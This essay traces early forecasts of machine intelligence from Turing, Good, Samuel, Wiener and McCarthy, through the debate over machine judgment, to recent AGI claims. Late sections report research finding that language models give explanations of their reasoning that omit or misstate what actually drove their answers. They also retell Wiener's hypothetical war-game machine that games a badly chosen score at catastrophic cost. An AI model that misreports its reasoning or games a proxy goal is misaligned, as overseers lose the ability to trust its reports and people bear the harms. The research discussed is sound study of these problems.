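# Early Predictions of Machine Intelligence and How They Fared

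## What the early forecasters were predicting

Between about 1950 and the early 1970s, several of the people who built and programmed the first electronic computers predicted that machines would match humans in intellectual work, and many of them said when. The best known are Alan Turing, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. A timeline forecast is a statement of when machines will reach a given level of ability, expressed as a date, a range of years or the probability that they will reach it by a certain date.

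People now cite these old forecasts mainly in arguments about new ones, often to show that the field has promised too much from the beginning. Luke Muehlhauser tracked down many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and concluded that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate some of its most famous examples (Muehlhauser, 2016). Judging the forecasts fairly requires knowing what machines the forecasters had and exactly what they claimed.

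### The stored-program computer

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on, which earlier electronic machines did not do. To give a new job to ENIAC, an American machine of 1945, operators had to set switches and replug cables, which could take days. The first stored-program electronic computer to run was a small test machine at Manchester, nicknamed the "Baby", which ran its first program on 21 June 1948. According to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Small Scale Experimental Machine*, its main memory was a grid of 32 by 32 bits (128 bytes), and it had seven kinds of instruction. To change the program, an operator reset part of the memory from a simple keyboard. The first program found the highest factor of a number. Within days the builders tried it on 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, and it found the answer after 52 minutes and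 about 2.1 million instructions.

Maurice Wilkes and his team at Cambridge first ran EDSAC on 6 May 1949. Unlike the Baby, which was an experiment, EDSAC was a tool for working scientists, and the University of Cambridge's *Celebrating EDSAC* (2026) describes it as the first computer practical for general use. According to a separate technical history from the university, it had about 3,000 valves, ran about 650 instructions a second and, until 1952, had a memory of 512 words of 17 bits each, or roughly one kilobyte.

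In May and June 1951, five British computing pioneers explained their work on BBC radio. Jones (2004) examined the transcripts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Wilkes, the last speaker, told listeners that they could count the electronic digital machines then in operation on the fingers of one hand, and that no machine could yet play bridge. His own had been used to study the orbits of minor planets, the passage of radio waves through the upper atmosphere and the structure of crystals.

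Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained how a digital computer works. It has a store, which holds information; an executive unit, which performs single operations such as addition; and a control, which ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. His sample instruction is the ten-digit number 6809430217. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation, and the other eight give two positions in the store. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. Normally the control then moves to the next instruction, but some instructions make it jump to a different one, sometimes only if a condition is met. For example, if position 4505 contains 0, the control goes to the instruction in position 6707, and otherwise it continues in order. Conditional jumps allow a program to repeat the same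 instructions until some result appears.

Max Newman, the mathematician who had largely started the Manchester project, thought the power of the new machines came from loops, which make it possible to do a big job with a few instructions. If 100,000 operations needed 100,000 instructions, he said in his BBC talk, whoever punched the tape might as well do the sums with pencil and paper. Jones reasonably objects that the same tape could still be used for many sets of data.

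Because an instruction is a number, a program can do arithmetic on its own instructions. EDSAC's programmers relied on this for ordinary tasks such as working through a list, where the program repeated one instruction and changed the address inside it each time. Newman thought there was some justification for calling this an ability to learn from results.

### Why people asked whether it could think

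Newspapers called the machines "electronic brains", and most of the people who built them disliked the phrase. Douglas Hartree, the Cambridge physicist who opened the BBC series, warned that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", even when those instructions change other instructions. Turing disagreed, or at least thought Hartree's description applied only to how people then used computers.

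Turing set out his argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his talk in the 1951 series. He said that a digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and prints out results (though not, for example, a bulldozer), because a programmer can have it calculate and print what the other machine would print. He called this property universality. If a brain is a machine of the same broad sort, then a digital computer with the right program will behave like a brain. This would take only a larger computer of the existing kind and a program for it.

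Turing himself discussed several steps in this argument that are open to challenge. It must be possible in principle to predict what a brain will do by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. The computer must be fast enough, and Turing thought that existing ones might well be. It must also have enough storage, and he thought existing ones did not. He wrote that imitating a human brain would probably take at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester computer, which he had given the year before as about 165,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes.

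Lastly, somebody has to write the program. Turing compared this to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

Universality concerns what some program could do, so it cannot be used to estimate how long people will need to find that program. Once the hardware was general enough, predicting a date for machine intelligence largely meant guessing the pace of a kind of research that had hardly begun in 1951 and had almost no record to extrapolate from. Turing admitted that there were plenty of ideas and that nobody yet knew which of them were important.

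### Two routes to an intelligent machine

At the end of the decade, in a lecture at an IBM laboratory, the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good surveyed what work there was. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) distinguished two approaches. One was to imitate the physiology of the brain, and the other was to analyse the activities that people call intelligent and reproduce them by any convenient means, usually a program on a general-purpose computer.

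He illustrated the difference with a machine that must tell squares from circles. In the second approach, a programmer defines exactly what a square and a circle are on a grid of points, then writes a program that checks the grid against those definitions. Good reported that most work had taken this approach, including programs for checkers and chess and programs that proved theorems in logic and geometry.

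The first approach is meant to work without the definitions. Its leading example was psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells with partly random connections to a mosaic of light-sensitive points. In the simple version that Good describes, a cell that receives signals from *x* active points through positive connections and from *y* active points through negative ones outputs (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is a value that training can change. The experimenter shows the machine a shape and decides which of two response units should send reinforcement back into the network, which raises *v*. If all goes well, the machine learns to separate the shapes without being given a definition of a square.

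Good pointed out that it may be possible to imitate intelligence without first understanding it, by copying the structure of the brain. The hard part of designing intelligent machines is putting into conscious terms what people do unconsciously, such as recognising a face they could not draw. The idea of copying the brain was not eccentric at the time. Jones's *Brains, tortoises and octopuses* describes how BBC radio discussed computers, brain research and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines) as a single subject in the decade after the war.

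But the evidence for the perceptron was weak. Good complained that, as far as he knew, nobody had properly reported the experiments, that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and that the machine's success with squares and circles was a rumour. He guessed that efficient intelligent machines would eventually combine the two approaches, using a general-purpose computer for the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed and partly random networks for the rest.

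The evidence a forecaster can give for a date depends on how they expect machine intelligence to be built. Someone who expects to copy the brain can count its parts. Good, for example, compared the figure of about ten billion neurons with the likely speed and price of electronic components. Someone who expects to program intelligence task by task can only judge from existing programs how far skill at chess or geometry carries over to everything else. Some early researchers thought it would carry over very far. Muehlhauser quotes a later history that says they believed anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. The same history points out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

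### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that others can check has four parts: an event, a date, a degree of confidence and the conditions under which it applies. Suppose that in 1955 an engineer announces that computers will soon translate as well as people do. Nothing that happens afterwards could prove the engineer wrong, because the forecast has no date and no definition of translating as well as people.

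Suppose instead that the engineer predicts that by 31 December 1965, a computer will translate ten articles from Russian chemistry journals into English without human help, and that at least four out of five chemists who read Russian will judge all ten translations good enough to work from. The engineer gives this a 60 per cent chance, provided that governments keep funding translation research at the 1955 rate.

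On 1 January 1966, somebody can check whether the forecast came true. Deciding this by a stated criterion is called resolution, and the criterion here is the chemists' verdict. It may be a poor criterion, since chemists might accept clumsy English that a novelist would reject, and a program might handle only chemistry. These objections, which anyone could have raised in 1955, concern the importance of the event and don't make it unclear whether it happened.

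A forecaster's confidence is harder to check than whether the event happened. If no such program exists by 1966, that alone does not make the engineer wrong, because the forecast allowed a 40 per cent chance of that outcome. Percentages can be tested only over many forecasts, when about six in ten of the events a forecaster rates at 60 per cent should happen. Forecasters often instead give the date by which they think the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, called their median forecast. Many early forecasts give no figure at all, and Muehlhauser notes that even the earliest expert survey he found does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

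If the engineer said in advance that the forecast depended on government funding, and governments cut that funding in 1958, the forecast should count as neither right nor wrong. A forecaster who first mentions funding after the date has passed is making an excuse, though it may be a valid one.

Real forecasts are seldom this tidy. In 1959 Good guessed when "a really useful artificial brain" would arrive. His forecast has all four parts, but a hasty reader could easily combine them wrongly. His "odds on" refers to the brain arriving within a century, and his range of years applies only if it does. He attached no probability to the range itself and did not define "really useful".

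### What counts as human-level intelligence

Translation is fairly easy to define, but most of the early forecasters had in mind something much broader, a machine that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Later writers call this human-level machine intelligence, and artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the current name for much the same target. Neither term has an agreed definition. Turing faced the same problem in 1950, when he declined to define "think" and instead proposed his imitation game, in which a judge exchanging typed messages must tell a machine from a person.

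Part of the trouble is the word "human". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and that nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the scores or what resources each side may use. The engineer's first announcement has the same gap, since a translator could be a bilingual schoolchild or a professional with a dictionary and a free week. The paper concludes that "human-level" cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That may be so, but a forecaster only needs to name the people, the tasks and the test. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one definition common in expert surveys requires machines that could do most people's occupations at least as well as a typical person. "Most" and "typical" still leave room for argument, but much less than "human" alone.

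The word "genuine" causes a different problem, because two people can agree on everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. This happened in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. More experiments would not have settled that dispute. The paper also mentions a literature survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

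Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the systems and so have an interest in how it is defined. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that these definitions tend to become tied to the features of each company's own models. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that much of the confusion over whether AGI is near or already here comes from people using different definitions without saying so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges, however, that some disagreements about dates are real empirical disputes.

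In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore looked at tests that researchers had proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. Because the test setup can change the score this much, anyone who sets a numerical threshold also needs to specify how it will be measured.

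R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year Huang considered AGI achieved, defining it as an AI agent that can create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. A forecast of AGI by 2026 would therefore be correct under his definition but, by his estimate, wrong if AGI required building a company like Nvidia.

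## Machines that seem intelligent to the people who designed them

One objection is that a computer only carries out its programmer's instructions, so any intelligence in the results is the programmer's. If this were right, all of these forecasts would fail, however the forecaster defined success. Ada Lovelace gave the classic version in the 1840s when discussing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

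A century later the idea had become a saying. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good recalled often hearing at symposia that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, "except when it goes wrong". He added that early computers went wrong very often, but never in an intelligent way. He thought the saying had helped explain those machines to newcomers but was becoming less convincing now that programs played checkers and proved simple theorems.

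Turing noticed that the word "only" does not appear in Lovelace's sentence. Hartree, who quoted her in a 1949 book, also read her cautiously. He wrote that her remark did not rule out a machine that could learn, but that the machines then built or planned did not seem to be of that kind. Turing agreed and added that if any digital machine can learn, the Analytical Engine could in principle have learned too, because it was universal. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, thought that Hartree had overlooked this.

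### Turing's replies

One variant of the objection is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He thought the objection came from people's tendency to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, programmers would know all the results of a program as soon as they had written it, and there would be no point in running it.

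Surprise is still a weak test, since it may show only that the programmer was careless. Turing did not expect it to silence his critics, and his discussion of learning is a better reply. He had trained a simple "child machine" with a punishment signal, which made it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal, which made it more likely to. He taught it a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

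In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. The machine can learn without breaking its rules because the procedure for learning stays fixed while the lesser rules it works on change, much as laws change under a constitution.

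Turing had already considered the observer's part in this in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He argued that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If they can explain and predict its behaviour, or can see little plan in it, they aren't tempted to call it intelligent. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them had worked out its rules.

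### Good's criterion of judgment

Good turned a similar idea into something closer to a criterion. In his 1951 review of Hartree, he took a machine that thinks for itself to be one that handles symbols "in a non-predictable but useful manner". He thought it would need a source of randomness, which a programmer could supply by putting random numbers in the store. At this stage he was wary of the word "judgment", pointing out that it hardly suits desk calculators, even though some of them make decisions when they divide.

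In a 1958 talk, printed in two parts in Computers and Automation (1959), Good asked whether a machine could make probability judgments. By this he meant comparisons between degrees of belief, such as "rain tomorrow is more likely than snow". People can use the mathematics of probability to derive new comparisons from old ones. For example, someone who also thinks that snow is more likely than hail can deduce that rain is more likely than hail. A computer could make this deduction, but Good would not call the result the machine's own judgment, because it follows from what the operator put in.

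Good then saw that if the programmer specifies exactly how the machine is to reach its judgments, people will say that it is merely applying a rule. The specification therefore has to be imprecise, and the machine has to supply the rest through training. He imagined a partly random network much like the perceptron. After a correct answer, its teachers would pour a chemical over the network to make the cells it had just used fire more easily. He thought that if such a machine turned out well and was very complicated, people could fairly say that it made its own judgments, because they would not know how it made them.

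In a note to his 1962 essay, Good wrote that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgment when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected reinforcement, meaning training by reward and punishment, to produce such decisions.

A machine can't count as intelligent just because its designers are unable to explain its output. Nobody can say why a random-number generator produced a 7, but we don't call it intelligent. Good also saw that a machine printing probability judgments at random would soon contradict itself, so something in its design has to make it reasonably rational. He asked for a consistent set of beliefs, at least after training, and in 1951 he had already asked for usefulness.

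It also matters who fails to understand the machine. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program baffled outsiders, but Turing had written its rule himself, so it made no judgments in Good's sense.

### Whether an explanation abolishes the judgment

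Good's worked example, in the second part of the *Computers and Automation* article, is a chess program. It calculates forced sequences of moves, such as exchanges of pieces, until it reaches a quiet position. It then estimates the odds of winning from that position with a formula of this kind:

log(odds of winning) = *αa* + *βb* + *γc* + …

Here *a*, *b* and *c* measure different advantages, such as extra pieces or control of the central squares, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights. Because the logarithms add, the advantages multiply the odds. Good estimated from some statistics of master games that White starts with odds of about 1.4 to 1. He believed moving first was worth about a fifth of a central pawn, so a whole pawn multiplies the odds by 1.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.

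The machine would start with random weights. After each estimate, the instructor would tell it whether the odds were too high or too low, and it would adjust the weights a little. Good had not worked out the details of the adjustment. If all went well, the machine would eventually give sensible odds, and someone who did not know its weights would not know how it arrived at those odds.

But anyone could find out the weights by experimenting on the machine. Good replied that psychologists should likewise be able to find out how people make judgments, and that for all anyone knows, people make them by unconscious calculation. If explaining how the machine makes a judgment shows that it isn't really judging, the same would be true of a chess master once psychologists could explain how he chooses his moves.

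I find this persuasive only as a reply to someone who treats the explanation as proof that there was never any judgment.

Good's criterion has the odd consequence that a machine would stop making judgments once its designers understood it, even if the machine had not changed. The criterion works better as an account of when people are inclined to speak of judgment, which is all that the 1962 note claims.

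AI researchers have long complained about this inclination. An essay in The American Scholar quotes the computer scientist Martha Pollack, who said that once researchers solve a problem, people see the solution as just another computer system. The essay defends Lovelace's position and responds that "any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology."

Good conceded that a machine that only sets its own weights makes judgments in a "rather thin" sense. Any statistical formula that a computer fits to data also makes judgments in that sense. He would have been more impressed by a machine that chose the form of the equation, and even more by one that formed new concepts, such as the chess player's idea of doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file). If a machine made judgments in the convincing sense, people would understand them hardly better than they understand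 each other's.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already written a checkers program that set its own weights, and he published a detailed account of it in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1959.

To choose a move, the program generated its own legal moves, the possible replies and its answers to those replies. It looked further ahead wherever a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. It then scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features, much as in Good's formula. The features included the difference in pieces, control of the centre and freedom to move.

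Finally, the program worked backwards from those scores, taking the highest score at each of its own turns and the lowest at each of its opponent's. Suppose one move leads to a score of at least 2 whatever the opponent does, while another leads to 6 after a poor reply and −3 after a good one. The program would play the first move, because 2 is better than the −3 it could get from the second.

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In one, the program stored positions it had encountered and the scores it had calculated by looking ahead from them. When a later search ended at a stored position, that position's score already reflected several further moves, so the program in effect searched deeper.

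The other method changed the weights. Suppose the formula gives the current position a score of 1, but looking ahead gives it 4. The look-ahead score takes in more of what is about to happen, so the program treated the difference as an error in the formula and adjusted the weights to reduce it. The program practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during play. When the learning copy won, the fixed copy adopted its formula. The formula used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and the program swapped the least useful ones for others on the list. Samuel fixed the weight on pieces himself so that the program would keep playing to win.

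Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of practice to play better checkers than its programmer. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of the game's features, without specifying how much weight each should have. The program could not add features to the list, and anyone could print out its weights, so it made judgments only in Good's thin sense.

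A later version of Samuel's checkers program became famous for winning one game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom the publicity described as a former Connecticut champion. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote the much stronger checkers program Chinook, disputed that description and blamed the loss on an obvious mistake by Nealey. Nealey won a rematch the next year. In 1966 two of the world's best players, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, won all their games against the program. These losses show that the program had not mastered checkers, but they don't contradict Samuel's claim that it had become a better player than he was.

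### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew a much larger conclusion from the checkers programs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. The historian Hong (2004) opens *Man and Machine in the 1960s* with this article.

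Wiener's evidence was that a learning program could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, a little longer than Samuel's own figure. He said people who had played against such programs found originality in the programs' tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He admitted the programs were clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy at every stage. His description of the learning does not quite match Samuel's method. Wiener's machine pauses to calculate which weights would best have separated won games from lost ones, whereas Samuel's program adjusted its weights during play.

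His main argument does not depend on that detail. He allowed that people might be able to understand any machine they built, sooner or later. But a machine works much faster than its designers can analyse it, so they may understand what it did only after the damage is done. (He also feared machines that carry out a stated purpose to the letter.)

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in an article he called a refutation. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He accepted that programs might one day change their own rules, and even that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had instructed them how to proceed. He wrote that anyone who believes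 a machine could develop a will of its own must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel, who made the denial, had written the program that was Wiener's best example. He was right that the program had no aim except the one he gave it. But he had put in a procedure for finding weights without knowing which weights it would find. If "put in" is broad enough to cover the resulting skill, his denial no longer conflicts with much of what Wiener claimed. Wiener's point about speed also still stands, since a designer can supply every rule and still be too slow to foresee the result. As for Samuel's dilemma, Turing had been quite willing to suppose that a brain is a kind of machine.

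Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. Commenting later on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he praised it as level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 article, and wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel's side of the argument also appeared in the business magazine *Fortune*, where Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. This is true but settles little, because, as Turing had pointed out, people can be ignorant of the logical consequences of things they know.

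### A proof credited to a computer

In 1962, Good wrote that some programs had found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.

In the triangle AOB, sides OA and OB are equal. The usual school proof adds a line from O to the base and compares the two halves. The proof that Good admired needs no extra line because it compares the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA. Side OA of the triangle matches side OB of the image, side OB matches side OA, and the angle at O is the same in both. Two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match, so the angle at A equals the angle at B.

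The story that a computer discovered this proof spread widely, and *From Pappus to today* (2016), Deakin's history of the proof, opens with a version of it. ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) reports Deakin's finding that Marvin Minsky said in a 1981 *New Yorker* interview that he had produced the proof himself, "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". Pappus of Alexandria had already found the proof in about 320 AD, and the Oxford mathematician C. L. Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, made fun of it in the nineteenth century.

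Programs that proved theorems in Euclidean geometry did exist, and Minsky dates the first attempts to around 1958 in a Web of Stories recording. But Good named no program that found this proof, and Minsky's account undermines Good's example. Minsky's work on paper does suggest that a few mechanical rules can lead to a proof that a good mathematician was not looking for, but it is not evidence that a machine had outdone its programmers.

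### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously in the style of a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. ELIZA impressed its users but not Weizenbaum, which was the opposite of the effect Good was interested in.

The program looked for keywords in what the user typed, picked the highest-ranked one and applied a pattern attached to it. Given "It seems that you hate me", for example, it could match "you" and "me", keep the words between them and reply "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

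Weizenbaum knew why ELIZA gave each of these replies. When he introduced the program, he remarked that such a program loses its magic once someone explains its workings plainly enough, and the observer thinks, "I could have written that." Yet some users confided in it, and Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. By Good's criterion, ELIZA made no judgments. It seemed intelligent to users because they did not understand how a simple program worked, whereas Good was interested in machines that their own designers could not explain.

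### What developers can explain about language models

Language models come much closer to Good's convincing sense of judgment. A training procedure adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts text well, and further training rewards the kinds of answer developers want, so developers do not write the rules by which the model answers. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses some words over others.

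Interpretability research tries to explain how models produce their answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They built a substitute for part of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer, then tested the result by changing features inside the original model.

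When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to approximate the answer and another to compute its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it generated a description of the method taught in schools, in which one adds the units and carries the one. This was a plausible explanation of addition, but it did not describe the computation the model had performed.

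*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another 2025 paper, found the same gap in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about 39 per cent. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's effect on the answer.

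Tracing a model's computation directly is more trustworthy, but in 2025 it was slow and often failed. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those accounts covered only part of what the model had done. Anthropic reported that tracing the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

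## Literal machines and interpreting machines

Programmers in 1950 had to spell out every step of what they wanted, and many early forecasts depended on whether this would change. Anthropic's researchers could later question Claude in ordinary sentences. A literal machine does exactly what its instructions say, even if the instructor wanted something else. An interpreting machine uses context to work out what the instructor wanted and acts on that. Several writers of the period noticed this difference, though they did not use these terms.

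Suppose that on 31 March the manager of a small firm says, "Send a reminder to everyone who hasn't paid." A programmer writes a loop that prints a letter for every ledger entry with an empty payment column. Mrs Adams, whose £40 was due on 1 March, rightly gets a letter. Mr Brown gets one too, though his invoice went out yesterday and he has thirty days to pay. Ms Clark has paid £5 of the £500 she owes, so her column isn't empty and she gets no letter. Mr Davis gets a reminder to pay for a faulty heater that he has already sent back.

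A competent clerk would handle Brown and Clark correctly without being told how. The clerk knows that reminders are for collecting overdue money and that "paid" means paid in full. Davis is harder because the clerk would have to connect the ledger with his letter of complaint, realise that a reminder might make things worse, and perhaps ask the manager. An interpreting machine needs this knowledge and the ability to judge when a wrong guess would do more harm than asking.

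A more careful programmer could add rules for due dates and part payments. The machine would then handle Brown and Clark correctly, but it would still be literal, because a person had foreseen their cases. An interpreting machine also runs a program, and it carries out each operation as blindly as Hartree said. But nobody has to foresee every case when writing the instruction.

Interpreting instructions can cause mistakes too. If the firm was about to run out of money, the manager may really have wanted to hurry Brown along, in which case the clerk's good sense would have done harm. It is also easier to check whether a machine followed the wording than whether it guessed the intention correctly.

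### What writers of the period noticed

In their 1959 textbook, *An Introduction to Electronic Data Processing*, Nett and Hetzler pointed out that people seldom need detailed instructions because they fill the gaps from experience, and that we may have lost sight of this. They compared the computer to an army of dim workers "whose conceptualization is entirely literal". They considered this literalness only partly a defect, since human workers also improvise when it doesn't help the job.

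In his *Fortune* article, Burck wrote that a computer must be told how to do something as well as what to do. He quoted the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who thought this made computers risky for social and political decisions. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, but a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated. Burck also took an example from an article in *Science*, in which a computer plots the route of a new highway from physical factors. It ignores how ugly the road will be, though its route might be the correct answer to the problem as stated.

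Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, was more concerned with communication. In *Time Is*, Campaigne (1964) retold the story of Roger Bacon's talking head, which speaks three times to a foolish assistant and then smashes itself. He thought that a thinking machine that could not communicate with people might as well not exist, and that the exchange of information between people and machines needed improvement more than anything else. He also said that researchers spend more effort on questions than on answers, because a properly stated question can usually be answered quickly. If so, a machine that needs a perfectly stated problem leaves people with most of the work.

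*Synergy and Artificial Intelligence* (Conant, 1972), a report from the Los Alamos laboratory, came closer to describing an interpreting machine. Conant hoped that research would soon make computers less rigid, so that they would accept incomplete information. They would then have the same choice the clerk has over Davis, which is to work out how to complete the information or to report what is missing and request more.

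J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of American computer research, proposed a way to manage without such a machine. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he wanted people and computers to work together closely enough to avoid "inflexible dependence on predetermined programs". People would set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. People would also do the interpreting, and could correct the machine as they went.

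Samuel told Burck that in twenty years or so businessmen might be able to discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with other employees. In 1984, however, most office workers who used computers typed fixed commands or chose from menus. Something close to what he described reached ordinary offices only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener worried about what a literal machine would do once it became good at its task. In a 1960 article, he imagined a machine that learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, even national survival.

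Suppose the rules award a point for each enemy base destroyed and subtract nothing for cities lost. One plan destroys five bases and loses no cities, while another destroys six bases and loses twenty cities. The machine chooses the second plan because it scores six points rather than five. More practice doesn't help, because it only makes the machine better at finding plans of this kind.

Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

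Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book that grew out of lectures he gave in 1962, according to Arbesman's *The Monkey's Paw*. Arbesman's title comes from a W. W. Jacobs story in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from their son's employer then brings them £200 in compensation because the factory machinery has killed their son. Wiener called the magic in such tales "singularly literal-minded" and expected automation to be literal-minded too.

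The couple never said that they wanted their son to live, because no human listener would need to be told. People often leave out of an instruction the conditions that matter most to them, so asking them to be more careful will prevent only some of the omissions. Wiener still asked for more care. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned that the future would be a struggle against the limits of our intelligence, not "a comfortable hammock".

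Samuel's reply that machines have no will of their own does not answer Wiener's warning, because the war-game machine could do harm without a will if its score were badly chosen. But Wiener did not estimate how often people would choose scores badly, and the danger he described is greatest when a machine is too fast to stop. In Licklider's arrangement, a person would review the plan before it was carried out.

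### McCarthy's advice taker

John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name a few years earlier, wanted a machine that people could instruct without writing procedures. He described it in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper for a conference at Teddington near London in 1958, published the next year. (Campaigne knew of it. The paper appears in his bibliography, which the bookseller Ptak reprinted in full.)

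McCarthy called his proposed program the advice taker. Its users would improve its behaviour just by telling it about its situation and what they wanted, and they would need to know little or nothing about how it worked. He said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

In his example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has statements in a logical notation that the person is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. It also has general rules:

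- If one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, the first is at the third.
- A person can walk between two places at home.
- A person with a car can drive between two places in the county.

The program deduces from these that the person can walk to the car and drive it to the airport, and it recommends doing so. If the car were at a garage across the street, a user could tell the program so and add a rule about crossing streets, without changing the rest of the program.

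The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, thought the paper half-baked. He objected that the conclusion did not follow from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper or the person might cancel the flight. This is a fair criticism of the example, because the premises show only that driving would work, not that the person should drive.

McCarthy had only a proposal in 1959. Fischer Black, later famous for his work on pricing stock options, developed part of the idea into a question-answering program for his Harvard thesis in 1964. McCarthy later identified a deeper difficulty, which he called the qualification problem. A rule that a rowboat can carry people across a river holds only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, the boat doesn't leak, and many other conditions are met, and nobody can list them all.

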